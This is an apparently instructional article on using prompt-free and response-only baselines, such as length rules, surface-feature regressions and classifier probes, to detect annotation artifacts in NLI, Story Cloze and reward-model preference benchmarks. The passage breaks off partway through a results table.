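# Response-only and prompt-free baselines for detecting artifacts in preference test pairs

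## What the test is and where it comes from

A reward model is a language model that returns a number instead of text. Given a prompt and a response, it scores how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bad scores produce a bad chatbot, so developers have reason to test the reward model on its own first.

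Reward models are usually tested on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model scores both responses, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) used this scoring for RewardBench, the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models.

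For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a test pair might have "Canberra" as the chosen response and "Sydney" as the rejected one. Nobody could label this pair without the prompt, because the labels would switch if the prompt asked for the capital of New South Wales.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B for prompt x:

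P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If "Canberra" scores 2.0 and "Sydney" scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the probability is about 77%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts r to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))) over the training pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

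Only the difference counts, and this has a consequence for testing. Write the score as a sum, r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y), where a depends on the prompt alone, b on the response alone, and c on how well the two fit together. Then a cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [b(A) − b(B)] + [c(x, A) − c(x, B)]

The first bracket does not depend on the prompt. Pairwise accuracy counts a win the same whether it comes from the first bracket or the second. A reward model with c = 0 everywhere, which ignores prompts, can therefore score well if the first bracket alone ranks enough pairs correctly.

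A prompt-free baseline is a rule or classifier that guesses which response in a pair was chosen without seeing the prompt. Its blind accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Suppose a baseline has a blind accuracy of 70% on a benchmark, and a reward model scores 75% on the same pairs. The reward model may be good at judging whether a response answers its prompt, or it may have learned what chosen responses tend to look like, and the score alone doesn't show which. An artifact is a regularity that predicts the label because of how people made the data, not because of the quality being tested. Researchers have published few blind accuracies for reward model benchmarks. The method, and most of the evidence that it finds artifacts, comes from two older language tasks.

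### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. The best-known dataset, the Stanford corpus SNLI, has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. The guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. For this caption, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

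In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. They used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results. The prompt-free baselines for reward models are derived from this method, which is called the hypothesis-only baseline.

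The clues came from shortcuts that workers took. To write something true, they generalized, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". To write something merely possible, they added a detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason. To write something false, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or said the people in the photo were asleep, which ruled out whatever the caption described them doing. Cats appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The guidelines may have reinforced these patterns, because their own example included animals, the outdoors and a purpose clause. No single cue word was very frequent, so the classifier's success depended on combining many of them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a later attempt to train models not to rely on such cues, still lists the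 negations "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction.

Length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

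The fault is in the distribution of the examples, so checking them one by one will not find it. Each example can still be correct, since a sentence containing "nobody" may in fact contradict its premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much the artifacts had inflated the leading systems' scores. They called a test example Easy if fastText had labeled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard otherwise, and scored three strong neural models on each part. The best of the three got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On the first MultiNLI test set, it got 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part. The other two models had gaps between Easy and Hard that were at least as wide.

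They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The split alone supports a slightly weaker claim. fastText scores zero on the Hard part by construction, and a model that used only the same cues would do very badly there. With three labels to choose from, a score above 70% means that the neural model was making substantial use of the premise. Some Easy examples may also be easy for legitimate reasons. Still, about two thirds of the examples behind the 86.5% could be solved without the premise, which readers could not tell from that figure if they took it as a measure of inference.

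In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the check on ten datasets, using a neural sentence encoder instead of fastText. They grouped the datasets by origin. In elicited data, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In judged data, people labeled existing sentence pairs. Recast data was converted automatically from other language tasks. They again compared the results with always guessing the most common label.

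| Dataset | Examples | Origin | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | 425,000 | Elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
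| MPE | 10,000 | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The baseline beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gains on the two elicited ones. That fits the idea that people who write to order leave traces of what they were asked to write. But the four datasets on which it gained nothing are also the four smallest. They may be clean, or they may be too small for a neural network to learn their clues. There is some separate evidence that MPE is cleaner, since its words are spread more evenly across the labels. In the SNLI sample that Poliak and colleagues counted, by contrast, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions. The question remains open for the other three, and it matters here because reward model benchmarks are small. The four core sections of RewardBench hold 2,985 pairs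 in total, fewer than DPR.

The baseline scored high on two of the recast datasets for different reasons. FN+ contains false hypotheses made by swapping in a word that was not a proper paraphrase, such as "That is the way the system creations", so the baseline could use bad grammar to predict the label. Of 50 hypotheses that it correctly called not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly called entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses state that something was sentient, and the baseline got them right because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. It scored 86.6% on SPR, compared with 80.6% for the best published system. Poliak and colleagues regarded this as a different category of bias because the pattern exists in the world and not only in the dataset.

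### The Story Cloze Test

The Story Cloze Test is the closest predecessor of the preference test pair because it also offers two candidates. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a test of common sense. A system receives four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and must choose the right ending. In one item, Karen and her new college roommate go to an exhilarating concert. The right ending is that they became good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hated her roommate.

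For each story, the designers had one worker write both endings, so personal style could not separate right from wrong. Each ending had to mention a character from the story and make sense on its own. Three other workers then rated every completed story, and only 3,742 of the 13,500 items were kept. The designers stated that nobody should be able to answer an item without its story. They also tried a rule that chose the ending whose main event had more search engine hits, and it scored 52.0% on the test set, barely above the 51.3% from always choosing the first ending. Their best system, which used the stories, scored 58.5%, while people scored 100%.

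A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4% with a classifier that had no access to the stories, 2.3 points below the best system of the time. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 3,366 endings from the development set. Its features were the length of the ending, short sequences of words (with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech) and sequences of four characters. It correctly labelled 64.5% of endings as right or wrong when it judged them one at a time. The researchers raised this to 72.4% by using the pairing. Whenever both endings of an item got the same label, they reversed the less confident one. The two-candidate format thus made blind guessing easier, and preference test pairs have the same format.

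The same researchers also built a neural language model that did take the story into account. Choosing the ending that was more probable given the story scored 55%. Dividing that probability by the ending's probability without the story, to correct for endings made of common words, raised the score to 67.7%, still below the blind classifier. Combining the language model's figures with the style features reached 75.2%, a new record. Mihaylov and Frank (2017) independently found the same effect in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*. Their best system scored 72.4% with the story and 70.7% with only the two endings, so the story added just 1.7 points.

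Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to the writing task. The same person wrote both endings, but people write differently when asked for a sensible ending than when asked for a wrong one. Right endings had more pronouns, more adjectives and more uses of "and". Wrong endings more often opened with a name and used more negative words, such as "hates". Even two right endings differed if they were written under different circumstances. The classifier could tell the last sentence of a worker's own story from a right ending added to somebody else's story 68.5% of the time.

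Instructions to writers may help reduce stylistic artifacts. Writers for COPA, an older common-sense test with two alternatives per item, were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The style classifier that Schwartz and colleagues built scored only 53.2% on it, though they noted that COPA's smaller size, 1,000 examples, could explain part of this.

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, measured the original endings before rebuilding the test. Right endings were longer on average (8.7 words against 8.5) and more positive in tone, and both differences were highly significant. Yet a classifier using only length, tone and sentence complexity scored 50.3%. With thousands of sentences, a difference can be highly significant but too small to help predict which ending is right. Word sequences were much more predictive. A classifier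 using them alone scored 69.7%, and an ending-only classifier with all the features scored 71.5%.

For the new version, workers received complete five-sentence stories and changed the last sentence until the story no longer made sense, keeping its length within three words of the original. The ending-only classifier fell to 64.4%, an improvement but still well above 50%. The leading system, which used both the story and the endings, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the ending-only classifier. Much of its earlier lead probably came from cues in the old endings. Harder items are a less likely explanation for the drop, because a crude method that picks the ending closest in vocabulary to the story rose from 53.9% to 59.4%.

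### When language models do the writing

All these artifacts came from people in a hurry, but language models can produce stronger ones. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers using BERT, a neural text model, which scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

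The models' hypotheses contained much the same shortcuts as the crowd workers', but were more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Several words that gave away the label came from the examples in the instructions. The shortcuts were similar enough that a BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on human ones. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a simple classifier needed only ten words to exceed 60% accuracy on each model's data. With ten words from the human data, it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

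Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. When Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 examples from each source by hand, they agreed with GPT-4's labels 94.3% of the time, a higher rate than for any other source, including SNLI. Yet GPT-4's dataset was also the easiest to solve without the premise. The study used unfiltered model output, and filtering might have removed some of the repetition.

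Preference test pairs consist largely of model-written text, and some lack even the protection that the Story Cloze Test had. In one RewardBench subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one, so a classifier that can tell the two models' writing apart can pick the preferred response without seeing the prompt.

In a preference pair, unlike in inference data, one response can be better than the other in ways that anyone can see without the prompt. A blind accuracy of 50% is therefore not automatically the right target.

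## Starting with length and other surface features

The simplest prompt-free baselines count things in the responses, such as words, list items or exclamation marks, and ignore what the text means. They run in seconds on a laptop. When one scores above 50%, it is clear which regularity is responsible, which is harder to work out with a classifier that uses the whole text.

### The length rule

The first check is a single rule: guess that the longer response is the chosen one. Count the words in both responses of every pair, note how often the chosen response is longer, and count a tie as half a success:

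blind accuracy = (L + T/2) / N

Here L is the number of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, T is the number of ties and N is the number of pairs. If the chosen response is longer in 560 of 1,000 pairs, shorter in 380 and equally long in 60, the rule scores 59%. Ties count as half because a coin toss would get half of them right. If they counted as failures, the rule would score 40% instead of 50% on a balanced dataset where the chosen response is longer in 400 pairs, shorter in 400 and equally long in 200. Characters or tokens can replace words, though the choice of unit may change which response counts as longer in formatted text, where symbols for bold type and headers add characters but few words.

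A score well below 50% is a signal too. If the rule scores 35%, its reverse, "pick the shorter response", scores 65% on the same pairs. But choosing the better direction after seeing the labels inflates the score. On 25 pairs where length is unrelated to the label, the better of the two directions scores about 58% on average. It is safer to choose the direction on one part of the data and measure the score on another.

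### Length imbalances in preference data

Most published figures for the length rule come from data for training reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to three such datasets. For WebGPT, people compared 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and counts the one with more upvotes as chosen. For RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a dialogue, one with a prompt to be helpful and the other with a prompt to be unhelpful, and these prompts supplied the labels. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a figure for the test set of rm-static, a dataset derived from comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Both groups also trained ordinary reward models on the same sources.

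| Dataset | Longer response chosen (%) | Reward model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70 |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80 |
| rm-static (test set) | 58 | 70.1 |

The reward models beat the length rule on all four datasets, but the rule's margin above 50% is between 40% and 50% as large as theirs. A reader who saw only the reward model's 61.5% on WebGPT would probably not guess that counting words achieves half of its margin above 50%.

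Other results suggest that the models did use length, which this comparison cannot show. Singhal and colleagues had a language model write eight responses to the same prompt and correlated the length of each with its reward. The average correlation was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. They also found that when a reward model was confidently wrong about a training pair, the rejected response was usually longer. Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs by which response was longer. A reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7% where the chosen response was longer and 56.9% where the rejected one was. Another, built on Gemma2-9B, scored 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter below chance.

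Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, still cite the 2023 range of 56 to 63% as background on open preference data in general, although it rests on three datasets. A more recent analysis suggests that chosen and rejected responses are closer in length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which rm-static derives, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. Chosen responses were on average only 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones.

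That figure is consistent with the 58%, because the average lengths can be equal even when the chosen response is longer in most pairs. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words longer in six pairs, and the rejected response is 15 words longer in four. The mean difference is zero, but the length rule scores 60%. Oprea and Bâra also found that adding length as a separate input to their best reward model raised its pairwise accuracy from 72% to 75%, so length carried some usable information even though the averages were nearly equal.

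They also report near-balance on other features. Politeness markers were about equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and refusals occurred in 72 to 73% of both. That rate is hard to believe for single replies. Their printed sample pairs contain the whole conversation in both columns, and if their refusal detector ran on texts like these, it would have counted a refusal in an earlier, shared turn on both sides. Subtracting one word count from another cancels out shared text, but shared text can hide a difference in a yes-or-no feature. The surface features should therefore be computed from the final responses alone.

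### Cues that appear in only some pairs

Every response has a length, but most responses have no exclamation mark. For a cue like this, the rule is to pick the response that has it and to guess when both or neither do. If q is the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the cue, and r is the share in which only the rejected response has it, then

blind accuracy = q + (1 − q − r)/2 = 50% + (q − r)/2

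Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide an example. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in one field, such as medicine, and tested whether the preference spread to other fields. For comparison, they also trained reward models on 1,000 control pairs. Both responses in these pairs gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was labeled chosen. An exclamation mark appeared in 41% of the chosen responses and in none of the rejected ones. Looking for exclamation marks therefore solves 41% of the pairs, and guessing gets half of the rest:

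0.41 + 0.59/2 = 70.5%

The chosen responses were also 29% longer on average and had 37% more hedges (words such as "might" and "usually"), so a rule combining all three cues would probably do better than 70.5%.

These are training pairs, not a benchmark, and exclamation marks are arguably part of the politeness that the pairs were meant to teach. Still, the model seems to have learned something besides politeness. On a separate test set of harmful and sound advice, Puri and Prakash found that the rank correlation between the reward model's score gap and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 before training on the control pairs to 0.26 afterward. The harmful responses in that test set had more hedges on average, and the share of pairs in which the model preferred the harmful response rose from 0% to 9.5%. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may explain this increase. Another explanation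 they offer is that the politer responses in the control pairs tended to be vaguer, and the harmful responses in the test set tended to be more reassuring.

### Combining the features

A logistic regression can use many features at once. The list below is a reasonable start for chatbot responses, and automatic methods can generate more.

| Feature | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Words | Stretches of text between spaces |
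| List items | Lines that open with a dash, a bullet or a number |
| Headers | Lines that open with a hash sign |
| Bold text | Stretches between double asterisks |
| Negations | "no", "not", "never", "nothing", "cannot" and contractions such as "don't" |
| Hedges | "might", "could", "probably", "usually" and the like |
| Refusal phrases | "I can't help with", "I'm sorry, but" and the like |
| Exclamation marks | Each occurrence |

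For responses A and B, subtract each count for B from the same count for A. Call the differences d₁ to dₖ. The regression gives every difference a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

P(A is chosen) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.004 per word, 0.1 per list item and −0.3 per negation. If A has 50 more words than B, three more list items and one more negation, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the probability that A is the chosen response is about 55%.

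Using differences makes the answer independent of the order of the two responses. Swapping A and B changes the sign of every difference, and therefore of the sum. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a response that had a probability of 55% before the swap still has 55% after it. If all the differences are zero, both responses get 50%, and the pair counts as a tie.

This works only without an intercept, the constant that regression software normally adds to the sum. With an intercept of 0.5, the first of two identical responses would get a probability of 62%. Worse, files of preference pairs usually list the chosen response first, so a regression with an intercept could learn that the first response always wins and score 100% without using any feature.

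Most software won't fit a regression when every example has the same label, which happens if every difference is chosen minus rejected. Reversing a random half of the pairs, which flips both the sign of their differences and their labels, solves this. If the model has no intercept, the fitted weights stay the same. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable, but many scaling tools also subtract the mean. If the differences are all chosen minus rejected, subtracting the mean removes much of the signal.

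The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of counts in place of the reward. The regression is in effect a small reward model without access to the prompt, and its blind accuracy is directly comparable to the pairwise accuracy of a full-sized one.

The blind accuracy should be measured on pairs that were not used to fit the weights. Five-fold cross-validation does this by dividing the data into five parts, fitting the weights on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until every part has been predicted. Pairs that share a prompt or a response must stay in the same part (grouped cross-validation). Otherwise the regression is tested partly on responses it was fitted on. Overlap can be extensive, as in RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark that turns each original pair of responses into nine test pairs.

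### Subsets that point in opposite directions

Benchmarks often combine subsets from different sources, and a cue may point toward the chosen response in one subset and away from it in another. For example, if the longer response is chosen in 80% of pairs in one subset and 20% in another of equal size, the length rule scores (80 + 20)/2 = 50% on the whole benchmark. That is chance level, as if length had no effect. But a rule that picks the longer response in the first subset and the shorter one in the second scores 80%. Logistic regression fitted to the pooled pairs also misses the cue, because it gives length a weight near zero.

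The direction therefore has to be learned separately for each subset, within the cross-validation. The baseline then uses subset labels that a reward model doesn't have, but this isn't necessarily unfair, because the responses often reveal the subset. If shorter responses win among refusals and longer ones win elsewhere, a reward model can learn both rules, since it can recognize a refusal. Fitting each subset separately makes the estimates noisier, and on a subset of a few dozen pairs they may be useless.

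RM-Bench deliberately varies whether the chosen or the rejected response has the more elaborate style. Each response comes in three styles, which are short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every style of the chosen response with every style of the rejected one gives nine pairs. The chosen response is more elaborate in three of them (the Easy split), the rejected response is more elaborate in three (Hard), and the styles match in three (Normal). A rule that picks the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, averaging 50%.

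A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Its average of 66.9% does not show this spread. The model could often tell better content from worse when styles matched (Normal), but it did worse than chance when style favored the worse response (Hard).

Learning a separate direction for each of these splits would be a mistake. Such a rule would score 100% on both Easy and Hard, but only because a pair's split depends on which response is labeled as chosen. This check should use subsets that can be identified without the labels, such as those based on prompt topic or source.

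### The SURFACE6 audit

Most published audits of this kind cover data other than reward model benchmarks. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen datasets of answers, claims and other short texts. They used six features, which they call SURFACE6: the number of negations, whether the text opens with a negation, the rate of hedges, the number of words, the average word length and vocabulary variety (distinct words divided by all words).

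They mainly studied TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. TruthfulQA's creators introduced this version in 2025 because test-takers could exploit the older multiple-choice format, for example by looking for the odd one out.

Namjoo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 1,580 single answers, each labeled true or false, rather than to differences within pairs. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept both answers to a question in the same fold. The regression labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly without access to the questions. A version that compared the two answers to each question might do better, since using the pairing helped the blind classifier in the Story Cloze Test.

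They also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.715. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. The two answers can come from different questions. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC compares every true answer with every false one, while pairwise accuracy compares only answers to the same question. Suppose two true answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.3. A true answer beats a false one in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Pairwise accuracy is 100% if the questions pair 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.3, but 50% if they pair 0.9 with 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.6. We therefore cannot read the audit's AUC as a blind accuracy on pairs.

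To estimate the AUC expected by chance, Namjoo and colleagues repeated the audit 10,000 times, each time swapping the true and false labels within randomly chosen pairs. The AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance can't plausibly explain the original 0.715. They then removed features to see which ones mattered.

| Features used | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.9 | 0.715 |
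| Without number of negations | 62.5 | 0.641 |
| Without hedge rate | 68.0 | 0.707 |
| Without number of words | 68.4 | 0.709 |
| Without average word length | 68.8 | 0.690 |
| Without variety of vocabulary | 68.9 | 0.718 |
| Without opening negation | 68.9 | 0.714 |
| Without both negation features | 58.2 | 0.592 |
| Without word count, word length and variety | 68.5 | 0.674 |

Most of the predictive signal comes from negation. The table also shows that overlapping features have to be removed together, because removing them one at a time can understate their importance. Dropping the opening negation alone changes almost nothing, since an answer that opens with "No" also contains a negation and is still included in the negation count. Dropping both features lowers the AUC by 0.122, compared with 0.074 for dropping the count alone.

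Three words account for most of the effect. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. By the formula for rare cues, picking the answer that contains "no" and guessing otherwise gives a pairwise accuracy of 50% + (195 − 49)/(2 × 790), or about 59%. Although "nothing" never appears in a false answer, the same rule with that word gets only about 54% because so few pairs contain it.

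Some of this may be legitimate. When a question assumes a myth, the true answer is often that nothing happens, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation fits the subject. They still consider the pattern a flaw in a general test of truthfulness, because a model could exploit it without knowing any of the facts, and they used the six features to prune the benchmark.

The results on the other datasets range from almost complete separation to chance.

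| Dataset | Type | Texts | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Hallucination | 20,000 | 94.4 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Hallucination | 20,000 | 74.2 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 1,580 | 68.9 | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 6,692 | 62.2 | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Language inference | 6,607 | 55.8 | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Multiple choice | 4,848 | 60.5 | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Hallucination | 1,908 | 72.7 | 0.580 |
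| FEVER | Fact verification | 13,332 | 54.8 | 0.578 |
| ANLI | Language inference | 2,132 | 53.0 | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 54,012 | 58.3 | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 2,000 | 75.0 | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 3,270 | 61.8 | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Multiple choice | 3,676 | 50.2 | 0.509 |
| RTE | Language inference | 277 | 48.7 | 0.500 |

HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones made up by a language model. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Removing the length-related features lowers the AUC from 0.973 to 0.544. The better answer is usually the shorter one, unlike in most preference data, so a baseline that picks the longer response would do very badly even though the reverse rule would solve most pairs. HaluBench, another benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the audit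 of those examples gives an AUC of 0.971. In MedHallu, which pairs correct and hallucinated medical answers, length alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and all six features give 0.821, so checking only length would have missed a good part of the signal.

Namjoo and colleagues rank the datasets by AUC because accuracy can be misleading when most of the options are wrong. On OpenBookQA, the classifier's accuracy is 75.0%, but calling every option wrong scores about the same, and its AUC is 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Preference pairs avoid this problem because every pair has exactly one chosen response.

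The low AUCs in the table also need careful interpretation. PIQA tests everyday physical know-how with two candidate solutions per task, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.501 to 0.515. The interval just excludes chance, but any leak through these six features is tiny. RTE's AUC is exactly 0.500, but with only 277 texts its interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so RTE could leak about as much as FEVER does without the audit detecting it.

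A low score is also evidence only about the features in the audit. Namjoo and colleagues designed theirs with TruthfulQA in mind, and the word lists cover only English. On SNLI, a classifier using the six features labeled 55.8% of the hypotheses correctly with two possible labels. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which used the words themselves, did better even with three labels.

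## Training a classifier on the responses alone

A response-only baseline learns its own cues from the full text of the responses, without the prompt. It can therefore find cues that a surface-feature baseline misses because nobody thought to count them. On the revised TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly with six surface features. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a language model on the answers without the questions, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the task, because Namjoo and colleagues judged answers one at a time while the language model compared two. In the Story Cloze Test, using the pairing added about eight points. The rest of the difference probably comes from cues that the six features don't capture.

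Researchers call this kind of classifier a probe. They train it only to find out what information a dataset carries.

### Scoring the responses separately or together

The simplest probe is a reward model with the prompt left out. A network reads one response y and returns a number b(y), and training minimizes the average of

log(1 + exp(b(rejected) − b(chosen)))

over the training pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with b(y) in place of r(x, y). The probe picks the response with the higher score, and a tie counts as half a success. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines the accuracy of reward models in the same way, so the two figures are directly comparable.

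The network can learn any cue visible within a single response and can combine cues, for example by favoring short refusals but long answers elsewhere. Because it processes each response separately, it can't use the order in which a file lists them.

A classifier that scores each response separately can't learn a cue that lies in the relation between the two responses. Suppose that in half of a benchmark's pairs, somebody made one response by editing the other, so both open with the same sentence, and the longer one is chosen. In the other half, two different models wrote the responses, and the shorter one is chosen. One response alone doesn't show whether the openings match. If there are no other cues, separate scoring gets 50%, while a classifier that reads both responses together can get 100%.

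In *RRM*, a study on making reward models less sensitive to artifacts, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a model that receives the prompt, response A and response B, and outputs "A" or "B". The probability it assigns to "A" is its estimate of the probability that response A is better. Any Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this design. Deleting the prompt from the input turns the model into a response-only probe.

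The order of the responses now matters, so Liu and colleagues reversed pairs at random, together with their labels. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a more thorough method that formats each pair in both orders and subtracts one score from the other. The paper's reward models, which did see the prompt, agreed with human preferences more often when they compared two responses than when they scored each one alone.

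For a probe that outputs probabilities, let p₁ be the probability that it gives to A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it gives to B when B comes first. Averaging the two readings gives

P(A is chosen) = [p₁ + (1 − p₂)]/2

If p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.45, the result is 62.5%. A probe that has learned only to favor the first response might give 0.80 both times, in which case the formula gives 50%, a tie.

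A classifier that reads both responses together can detect more than one that scores each separately, but it also has more to learn, and with a few hundred pairs the separate scorer may well do better. Running both makes sense.

Neither design can find an artifact that involves the prompt. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber gave a hypothesis-only model for SNLI one extra word from the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with that word it solved 15% of the examples it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. A preference benchmark would have a similar flaw if refusals were chosen whenever the prompt contained the word "bomb" and rejected otherwise. A response-only probe might miss this flaw, because refusals could be chosen as often as they were rejected across the whole benchmark.

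### Word counts, small encoders and language models

Three kinds of probe are common. A bag-of-words model gives a weight to each word or short sequence of words. A small encoder is a neural network with up to a few hundred million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers, and BERT is the best-known example. A fine-tuned language model has billions of parameters and encodes a good deal of knowledge about the world.

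On SNLI, moving from words to encoders raised hypothesis-only accuracy only slightly, from 67% with fastText to between 69% and 72%. A bag-of-words model also trains in seconds, and its weights show which words it relies on. For preference pairs, it works like the regression on surface features, with the difference in each word's count between the two responses as the input. A few hundred pairs may contain ten thousand distinct words, so the regression needs a penalty on large weights to keep it from memorizing the training pairs.

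Chandak and colleagues provide the broadest results for fine-tuned language models. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to pick the correct answer on multiple-choice tests from the options alone. The tests included MMLU and SuperGPQA, which consist of exam-style questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also included HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Questions in another test, MMMU-Pro, come with images, which the model also did not see.

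| Test | Options | Chance (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (revised) | 2 | 50 | 83 |
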